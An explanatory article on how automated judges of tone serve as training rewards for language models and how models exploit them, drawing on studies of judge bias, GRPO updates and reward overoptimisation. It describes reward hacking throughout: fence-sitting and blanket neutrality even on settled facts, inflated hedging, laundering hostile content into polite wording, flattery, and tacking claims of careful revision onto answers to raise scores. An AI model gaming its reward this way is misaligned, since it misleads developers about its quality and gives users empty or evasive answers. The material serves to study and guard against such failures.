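# Automated Judges of Tone as Training Rewards, and How Models Exploit Them

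## How a judgment of tone becomes a training reward

An automated judge of tone is a program that scores how a text sounds, such as how positive, warm or neutral it is, or how evenly it treats the two sides of a dispute. Developers of language models use these programs in training. They score the model's answers with the judge, then adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score stands in for something the developers care about but cannot measure directly, such as fairness to readers who disagree with each other.

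Training on a score makes a model better at earning that score, which it can usually do in more than one way. An answer about abortion can score as balanced because it sets out both positions well, or because it contains almost nothing anyone could object to.

Large developers reward tone. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", which uses reinforcement learning to reward the company's model, Claude, for answers closer to a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The post does not specify what measures this closeness. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured metaphors about goblins.

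### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the developer's software picks a batch of prompts from a large set. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes one or more answers to each prompt. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so several answers to one prompt will differ. The judge scores each answer. An optimisation program then changes the model's parameters slightly, making the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. The software repeats this with new batches, often for hundreds of steps.

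The policy learns from a numerical score and is never shown a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical arrangement as a single reward at the end of the text and zero for every step before it. Even if the judge writes out reasons for its score, the update uses only the number.

That number is the proxy reward. What the developers want, and would measure if they could, is the true reward.

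Most set-ups also include a brake. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment with tone rewards, trained on a modified score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the judge's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to that answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of π(y|x)/ρ(y|x), averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Ziegler and colleagues needed the penalty because training the policy to raise a sentiment score without it would have led the policy to write incoherent text.

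### What a tone judge can be

The oldest and simplest judge is a fixed sentiment classifier, which returns a number for how positive a text is. Some classifiers use only rules, such as VADER, which returns a value between −1 and 1. *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards* (2024) used VADER as the reward for training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. Other classifiers are small neural networks. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) used a network trained on film reviews to reward GPT-2, and the average sentiment score on held-out prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80. Because a sentiment score was also the training target, the rise shows that training can move a tone score a long way, but not whether readers would find the new text more cheerful.

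A reward model learned from preferences is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number. People, or another model, pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and the network learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training objective, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. A score of 1.7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

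Ziegler and colleagues compared these two kinds of judge on positive tone. They trained one policy on a classifier that returned the log odds that a text was a positive Amazon review. They trained the other on a reward model learned from 5,000 comparisons, in each of which a person picked the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. Human raters preferred the second policy's writing 77% of the time. Both judges scored "positive sentiment", but they evidently rewarded different things. This is probably because cheerfulness looks different in a product review than in a novel, though the experiment did not isolate the reason.

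Current work relies on a third kind of judge, a general-purpose language model that applies a rubric (a set of written criteria). It reads the prompt, answer and rubric, and returns either a grade or a yes or no for each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to combine the yes-or-no verdicts into one number. Each criterion has a weight, positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. The judge's software adds the weights of the good criteria the answer meets to the absolute weights of the bad ones it avoids, then divides by the total of all the absolute weights.

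An invented rubric for a question about rent control has three criteria: presents the tenants' case (weight 2), presents the landlords' case (weight 2), and uses loaded language (weight −1, so an answer gets 1 point for avoiding it). An answer that gives only the tenants' case, without loaded language, scores (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. A refusal to discuss rent control also avoids loaded language, so it scores 1/5 = 0.2. An empty answer scores higher when more of the rubric's weight is on things to avoid.

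Developers can also combine several grades. *PERM* (2026), a method for training models to reply empathetically, takes the harmonic mean of three scores between 0 and 1, so a single low score sharply lowers the result. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of about 0.25.

The last kind of judge compares the answer with reference answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, had a language model write two "anchors" for each political topic, one with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant. Their judge takes in the prompt, the policy's answer and both anchors. It returns a position from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right one), so the best score is 3, in the middle. It also returns a helpfulness grade from 0 to 2. The training software converts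 both to points and multiplies them:

| Answer | Points for balance | Points for helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, reaches a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted, reaches a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, reaches a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, generic and empty | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Fence-sitting still scores higher here than open partisanship, but lower than a substantive answer with a mild lean. That ordering is a design choice, and the anchors also reflect choices. Phan and colleagues warn that if the pipeline that writes the anchors is skewed, the policy learns a skewed midpoint as its definition of balance.

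The main reason to use any of these judges is that tone has no correct answer to check against. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't look up whether a paragraph on immigration is fair. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made the general case for rubric judges on medical and scientific questions, where quality depends on several judgments at once. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that splitting quality into separate criteria makes it possible to score such tasks at all.

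Automated judges are also cheaper than any panel of human readers. In *Autorubric* (2026), a judge that scored how well answers followed instructions, rather than their tone, cost about $12 for 50 training steps. With 32 prompts a step and eight answers per prompt, it scored 12,800 answers for roughly a tenth of a cent each.

Automated judges can also be more consistent than human graders. When Anthropic graded answers for political even-handedness, in an evaluation rather than in training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This is good evidence that the grades are repeatable but weak evidence that they are accurate, because two graders can make the same mistakes.

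### One update, worked through

Much recent work uses an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. PERM and the political training of Phan and colleagues both run on it. Its idea is to grade on a curve. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the average of the group:

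advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt is "Is rent control a good idea?" The policy writes four answers, and a tone judge scores each for balance from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The answers and scores are invented.

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A. Argues against rent control, with accurate figures on housing supply | 2 | −1.41 |
| B. Tenants' arguments, then landlords' arguments | 3 | 0 |
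| C. Mostly the tenants' case, with a paragraph on landlords | 3 | 0 |
| D. Praises the question, gives both cases in matching bullet points, closes with "it depends on your priorities" | 4 | +1.41 |

The mean is 3. The deviations from it are −1, 0, 0 and +1, and their squares add up to 2. *EmoLLM* (2026) divides by four in its GRPO training with an emotional reward, which gives a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The deviation of +1 divided by 0.71 is 1.41.

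In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. The algorithm has no information about which part of answer D earned the 4, so the update makes all of it more likely. That includes the two fair summaries, which the developers wanted, but also the compliment, the bullet points and the noncommittal ending. The update also makes all of answer A less likely, including its accurate figures.

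A single update does little harm. Over thousands of prompts, the updates roughly cancel for a feature that appears as often in low-scoring answers as in high-scoring ones, but they reinforce any feature that tends to accompany a high score, whatever the reason. If answers that end with a verbal shrug score slightly better on average, such endings will become more common even though they aren't in the rubric.

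Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it magnifies small differences in a judge's fine-grained scores when the answers are nearly alike. If the four answers score 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the top answer's advantage is 1.73, larger than in the table, even though its lead is only 0.1 and may be an accident. When the scores are exactly equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. So once a policy gives the same bland answer every time, this part of the training cannot move it away from that answer.

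### True reward, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum, which they go on to use in experiments with deliberately planted biases:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

The true reward is the score the answer deserves. Bias is the part of the score that comes from features the judge systematically over- or underrates, such as length or flattery. Noise is random error. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias grows during training while the average true reward stalls or falls.

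If an ideal reader would have given all four rent-control answers a 3, then D's extra point and A's missing one are entirely bias and noise, and the policy learned nothing about balance from the update. Noise does little damage because the next random error will favour some other feature, but bias is tied to a feature that the policy can produce again on later prompts.

Under this strict definition, a policy is not hacking if its true reward and bias term rise together. This often happens early in training, before the true reward starts to fall.

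A harder problem, especially for tone, is that people disagree about what the true reward is. Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition. One of its traits has Claude discuss abortion or gun control without taking sides, whereas Phan and colleagues' judge withholds full marks for helpfulness from any answer that doesn't reach a verdict. A model that stopped giving verdicts on abortion would be doing what Anthropic asked, but under Phan and colleagues' judge it would be exploiting the reward. Calling a behavior reward hacking therefore always assumes some view of what a good answer is, and that view is rarely as secure for tone as it is for arithmetic.

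### Three ways to exploit a tone judge

Uniform neutrality is an exploit in which a model gives flat, non-committal answers to every question because the judge reliably scores them as balanced. If a user asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, the model replies that smoking is a much-discussed topic on which people hold a range of views.

Hedging inflation occurs when a model uses more qualifiers and caveats without being more uncertain. For example, it might write, "Paris is generally considered to be the capital of France, though readers may wish to consult further sources."

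Stylistic laundering is rewording content that a judge was meant to discourage so that it scores well. If the judge penalises hostile language, for example, "landlords are parasites" becomes "many observers question whether landlords contribute anything to the housing they profit from."

The three can overlap in a single answer, and their names are only descriptive labels, as papers use various names for these patterns. Phan and colleagues write of "uniform caution", "fence-sitting" and "verdict avoidance", all close to uniform neutrality, though their "uniform caution" also includes heavy hedging. Wang and colleagues list flattering tone and self-praise among the failures researchers have already seen in rubric-based training, and neither fits neatly into any of the three categories.

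## What automated judges get wrong about tone and style

Researchers can measure a judge's bias before training any policy against it. They change how an answer sounds without changing its content, then run the judge again. If the edit doesn't change the true reward, a consistent shift in the verdict is bias.

In most of these tests, researchers asked judges which of two answers was better overall, or how good a single answer was. They hardly ever asked judges to score warmth or balance, so applying the results to tone judges is an inference, and it is weaker for some biases than for others.

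### From answer order to anger

Early work on automated judges had little to do with tone. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed three judges pairs of similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. They also padded 23 answers by restating a list each already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

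The evidence that judges favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to call this a bias. In their best-known result, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, which helps explain why developers adopted such judges anyway.

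In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CALM, a framework that covers 12 biases in automated judges, including sentiment, and tests most of them by altering what the judge reads. For sentiment, they had GPT-4-Turbo write a better and a worse answer to each of 500 maths and science questions, then rewrite one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

Six judges compared each original pair twice and the pair containing the rewrite once. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the original pair was repeated, and the robustness rate is the share that stayed the same after the rewrite. A low consistency rate means the verdicts are noisy, and a large gap between the two rates means they are biased.

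These judges had very little noise, with consistency rates of at least 97%, but their robustness to emotion was only 65% to 80%. By comparison, 88% to 98% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words.

Each of those robustness figures is an average over eight conditions, because there were four emotions and the rewrite could fall on either answer. The average hides a large split, which two of the judges illustrate:

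| Emotion added | GPT-4o, better answer rewritten | GPT-4o, worse answer rewritten | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, better answer rewritten | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worse answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 73% | 97% | 61% | 98% |
| Sad | 34% | 98% | 26% | 97% |
| Angry | 24% | 99% | 26% | 97% |
| Fearful | 36% | 99% | 26% | 97% |

*Share of verdicts that stayed the same after the rewrite.*

An emotional tone often made a winning answer lose, but it almost never made a losing answer win. When the better answer sounded angry, GPT-4o changed its verdict about three times in four. A cheerful tone made the better answer lose more than a quarter of the comparisons it had won. So these judges penalised every type of emotion, and negative emotion most.

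In one published case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared two answers about whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both correctly said no, and it chose the more formal one. After that answer was rewritten in an angry tone, ending with "Get it right!", the judge still described it as more precise but chose the other, because "the confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users". It also called both answers accurate, although both gave the false reason that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever".

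The change of verdict may not have been a mistake, since many readers would also rather not have a dictionary question answered in that tone. Ye and colleagues assumed that tone shouldn't matter on factual questions, and they designed CALM to work without human raters. Their results are strong evidence that tone greatly affected these judges' verdicts, but weaker evidence that it made the verdicts worse.

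### Comparing judges with people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did ask people. They studied five features that are common in text from language models:

- length, meaning extra words that add no information
- structure, mainly lists where prose would do
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's views and flattery
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

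Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for sycophancy using counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. GPT-4o first added flattery to an answer, then rewrote the flattering version to remove it. The judge compared these two rewrites and didn't see the original, because a model asked to add flattery will also smooth the grammar and swap words. Both rewrites carried GPT-4o's habits, so the comparison better isolated the effect of flattery.

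Each feature was tested on 100 pairs. The judges were four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference comparisons, and three general-purpose language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. For vagueness, which the researchers tested with questions about language-processing research, those three people were among the paper's authors.

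They used two measures. Skew is how often the judge prefers the version with the added feature:

skew = (1/N) · Σ 1[score with feature > score without]

Here N is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ideal skew is the same as the skew in people's choices, since people sometimes prefer a list.

Miscalibration is how often the judge and the human majority disagree about a pair:

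miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ | 1[judge prefers the feature] − 1[most people prefer it] |

A judge can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose people prefer the flattering version in the first five of ten pairs, and the judge prefers it in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair. A judge that chose by coin toss would have an expected miscalibration of 50%.

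The reward models did worse than a coin flip on vagueness and jargon, with miscalibration above 50% on both. They chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They preferred structure most strongly, choosing the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, so miscalibration on structure was low. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features.

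One pair compared a specific answer with a vague one about how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed particular models and what they had improved. The vague one had headings such as "Ongoing Challenges" and "Prospective Trajectories", with little content under any of them. Most of the human judges chose the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

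The two types of judge differed on sycophancy. The general-purpose models preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did. Most current work on tone rewards uses general-purpose models, the type that favored flattery more.

The human figure of 50% for sycophancy, though, partly reflects how little people agreed about mild flattery. The researchers' agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so it can't fall below 67%. For sycophancy it was 74%, which implies that all three people agreed on little more than a fifth of the pairs. A judge that picks mild flattery 80% of the time is much more consistent than the people were.

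### Where the bias comes from, and training it out

The training data partly explains these errors. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model trained on such comparisons can learn to use structure or jargon as a shortcut for predicting which answer people chose.

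Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured how strongly each feature correlated with the verdicts on their own pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. With other differences removed, the reward model leaned towards these features and people leaned slightly against them. The skew in the training data is clearest for structure and jargon, so it doesn't obviously explain the preference for vagueness.

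To fix this, they retrained the reward models on flipped pairs. They took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer people rejected. Each new example teaches the model to prefer the chosen answer over a rejected one that now has, say, jargon. They used 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly moved. The gains were very uneven:

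| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Miscalibration for sycophancy and structure may have risen slightly. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had started at or below the human rate on both. Flipped pairs always attach the feature to the losing answer, so they can't teach a model when a list or a word of agreement is welcome. Because the researchers retrained only the reward models, the experiment doesn't show whether a similar method would correct the general-purpose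 judges' bias toward flattery.

### Close calls and clear gaps

The benchmark in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives much smaller numbers for flattery. The researchers started with pairs of answers in which human annotators had picked the better one. A language model then added a feature to the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one. In one example from the sentiment test, the correct answer expresses regret that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the wrong answer calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater. The researchers counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became incorrect after these edits.

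They tested 18 judges. Four of the stronger general-purpose models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2) lost 3% to 8% of their correct verdicts to sentiment, 8% to 15% to sycophancy and 12% to 22% to attractive formatting. The seven reward models lost 5% to 15% to sentiment. Small models fine-tuned to act as judges did worst. One of these, Prometheus-7B, lost 51% to sentiment and 68% to confident phrasing.

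Even the low figures include some noise. Across all the biases in the benchmark, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong after the rewrites, but 291 went from wrong to right. But the benchmark may also understate weaknesses that judges share. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the rewritten pairs and discarded any on which it disagreed with the original human choice, which left 295 of the 500 sycophancy pairs. This removed pairs that the rewriting had spoiled, but it would also have removed pairs on which flattery fooled Gemini.

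Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a judge in both Bharadwaj and colleagues' *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and Zhou and colleagues' study. Flattery won 75% to 85% of comparisons in the first but overturned only 8% of this model's correct verdicts in the second, most likely because the studies paired answers differently. The first study's pairs had the same content, so the judge had almost nothing but flattery to choose by. Zhou and colleagues put the flattery in the worse answer, where it had to overcome a real difference in quality. Ye and colleagues similarly found, across their two datasets, that bias had larger effects where the answers were closer in quality.

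Cases where the answers are about equally good probably matter more for training, because GRPO often compares answers with much the same content. A judge that rarely prefers a flattering wrong answer to a plain right one could still consistently reward flattery when the answers are equally right. None of these studies trained a policy to check this.

The two tests of sentiment also gave conflicting results for GPT-3.5. Emotion swayed it less than any other judge in CALM, but in the newer benchmark sentiment made it lose 22% of its correct verdicts, far more than the stronger models lost. CALM's largest effects came from adding sadness, anger or fear to a good answer, whereas the newer benchmark mostly tests whether a judge can ignore enthusiasm in a bad one, which the stronger models did well. In CALM, too, making the worse answer cheerful changed only 2% to 13% of verdicts, so cheerfulness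 seems to sway these judges less than negative emotion does.

### Tone against other surface cues

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares tone with other cues on the same scale. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, one answer at a time. For each cue, the researchers made one version they expected to raise the score and another they expected to lower it.

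For sentiment, the plus version uses neutral, scholarly words and the minus version is emotional and disparaging, so the labels do not mean cheerful and gloomy. For example, one plain answer describes a man lying on moss. The plus version says that moss and trees are "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", while the minus version says that he lies on "wretched, damp moss".

The researchers broke the results down by cue for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta whose average score for the plain answers was 5.84:

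| Cue | Plus version | Change in score | Minus version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Scholarly, neutral words | +0.17 | Emotional, disparaging words | −0.07 |
| Authority | A plausible citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
| Bandwagon | Note that most reviewers liked the answer | −0.46 | Note that most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Refinement | Note that the answer was carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that it is raw, unreviewed output | −0.57 |

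Disparaging language lowered an answer's score by less than a tenth of a point, about a twentieth of the drop caused by a note about dissatisfied reviewers. In CALM, by contrast, an angry rewrite of the better answer changed most verdicts for five of the six judges. The gap may come from the different judges and questions, or from the target of the emotion, since CALM's angry answer scolded the reader and this one insults the moss. The format also matters, because a small penalty can decide a comparison between two close answers but barely change a score on a ten-point scale.

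The bandwagon result is also less damning than it looks. A report that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful is evidence about the answer, and a person who couldn't check the content might reasonably use it. Xu and colleagues' human raters judged the versions with and without such notes equal in quality, but they saw both versions and could tell that the answer itself hadn't changed.

The row on the careful-revision note may matter most to anyone using a judge as a reward. The note raised scores more than any other cue, and a policy can add one to every answer. The corresponding boast about reviewers lowered scores, so the judge wasn't rewarding every favourable claim.

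The breakdown for Llama-3.1-8B may exaggerate the problem for larger models. On average, the unfavourable (minus) version of a cue lowered scores by 0.85 points with this judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1. All seven judges lowered scores for unfavourable cues more than they raised them for favourable ones. If tone judges behave the same way, a policy would gain more by avoiding cues that lower its score than by adding cues that raise it.

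Xu and colleagues also examined the internal workings of three of the judges. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The researchers compared the hidden states for plain answers with those for answers that carried a cue, and from many such comparisons they extracted a direction, v, for each cue. They then altered the hidden state h at a single layer:

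h′ = h + α · v

where α sets the strength of the change. With the direction for the unfavourable bandwagon note, this shifted Llama-3.1-8B's scores for plain answers by 3.4 points, although no note was present. A random direction of the same size shifted them by 0.3. Subtracting the direction while the judge read answers that did carry the note undid about 61% of the shift in scores.

These directions also helped predict errors. On three held-out benchmarks, when a simple predictor compared a case in which the judge would lower its score with one in which it wouldn't, it ranked them correctly about 82% of the time. A language model that saw only the text managed about 63%. This suggests that the judge responds to a given cue in much the same way across subjects, a regularity that a policy could learn to use. The evidence for tone itself is weaker, however, because the six cue versions in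 the main steering experiments did not include sentiment.

### What human voters reward

If people like cheerful answers, a judge that scores such answers higher is reproducing a human taste. The largest body of evidence on that taste comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In a 2025 analysis, Arena used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the models' responses by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

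Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other tone except negative, including a narrow loss to very negative responses, which won 54% of the time. Arena suggests that very negative responses won because of requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult rather than a polite answer.

Those percentages are raw win rates, and they don't show that tone caused the wins. Stronger models might also happen to be more cheerful. To separate the two, Arena fitted a logistic regression, which in outline takes this form:

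log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + Σ weight × (feature of A − feature of B)

The features include tone, number of emojis, formatting and length. The fitting procedure finds the model strengths and feature weights that best match the votes. In an invented example, very positive answers have a raw win rate of 64%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.58. If the models that wrote them were stronger by 0.30, 0.28 would remain for tone, and tone alone would give a win rate of about 57%.

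After the adjustment, models with a strong emotional style, such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone kept a strong positive weight even when Arena left formatting out of the regression.

The adjustment can account only for what Arena measured. Arena warns that positive tone may go along with better answers. A model might sound upbeat when it has solved the user's problem and apologetic when it hasn't, and the regression would then attribute some of the solution's benefit to the upbeat tone. A language model also assigned the tone labels, so any bias in its labels carries over into the weights.

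Together, these votes and CALM are not enough evidence to conclude that people like emotion and automated judges don't. Arena's users asked whatever they wanted, including for jokes and roasts, while CALM used maths and science questions, where a flat tone may suit most readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people and judges the same pairs to test for flattery, but neither of these studies did so for emotion.

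### When sensitivity to tone is the task

By CALM's premise, a judge makes an error when it marks down an answer to a maths problem for sounding angry. If the developer had asked the judge to score warmth, the lower mark would have been correct. Whether the lower mark counts as bias therefore depends on what the developer asked the judge to score, so a robustness figure from a test of general quality doesn't automatically apply to a tone reward.

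*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined the scores that ten reward models gave to single-word answers to a prompt asking for the "greatest thing ever". Positive words scored higher than negative ones, and in eight of the ten models the score rose more steeply with sentiment among the positive words than among the negative ones. These results could reflect either a bias towards cheerfulness or sound judgment, since positive words are better answers to that prompt.

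The useful test for a judge of tone is to keep the tone the same, change something else, and see whether the score changes, which is close to the reverse of CALM's test. The prompt for Arena's classifier guards against one error this test can reveal by instructing the model to ignore how positive or negative the subject is and consider only the chatbot's style. Without that instruction, the model might classify a calm account of a famine as negative in tone because of its subject.

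Flattery and vagueness are harder to exclude because they can pass for warmth and balance, which a tone judge is supposed to reward. Telling the judge not to reward them may not be enough. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model used Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, to choose between answers. The researchers then fitted a reward model that gives each behaviour in a rubric a weight, and the weight for sycophancy was positive.

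Because those weights are visible, the researchers could fit a second version that does not allow a positive weight on an undesirable behaviour. This stops the reward model from rewarding flattery directly, but not through its other scores. If the judge grades flattering answers higher for warmth, the legitimate weight on warmth will still reward the policy for flattery.

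## What happens when a model is optimised too hard against an imperfect judge

Researchers found the biases described so far by testing judges on fixed sets of text. In training, the policy writes the text, and it can drift towards answers unlike any the judge was tested on. Usually, the proxy reward keeps climbing while the true reward rises, levels off and then drops. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to drop.

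Nearly all measurements of this curve come from rewards for general answer quality. A few experiments on sentiment and style are described below, but otherwise applying these measurements to tone judges is an inference.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracking the true reward during training would take human ratings at many points, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as better. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then learned from these labels. The researchers optimised a policy against one of the small models and used the gold model to measure the answers' true quality. Because the gold score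 was the true reward by definition, they could measure the small model's errors exactly.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but still shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

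Gao and colleagues set d equal to the square root of the KL divergence and found that two short formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy. The constant a reflects how quickly the true reward improves at first, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

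For example, with invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the true reward under best-of-n peaks where the slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = 3, a KL divergence of 9, where the gain is 3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.9. At d = 6 the gain is back to zero, and the selected answers are no better than the first one the policy would have written. Nobody would get that far in practice, because a KL divergence of 9 already takes about 22,000 answers per prompt, and 36 would take about 10 million billion.

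For reinforcement learning, let a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The slope is now a − b − b · log d, which is zero when log d = 2. The gain peaks at about 0.74, where d ≈ 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55. It then falls more gently than for best-of-n. At d = 12 the gain is still 0.62, and it reaches zero only at d ≈ 20. However, the peak is very sensitive to b. If b falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the peak moves to d ≈ 15.6 and the gain there rises to 1.25.

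These examples don't show which of the two methods is better. In the actual experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, but it reached a higher peak. KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing them because a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect quality.

### Why the true reward falls

Random error alone can't produce the fall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, with both averaging zero, the expected true reward of an answer with proxy score s is

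s · Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

When true quality and the judge's error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 has a true quality of 1 on average, and an answer that scores 4 has a true quality of 2. Selecting for high scores therefore yields only half the improvement the scores suggest, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing text outside the range the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model learns to reward length. It keeps doing so long after extra length has stopped helping, so the fall comes from bias rather than noise.

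Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they could take more optimisation before the true reward fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that were.

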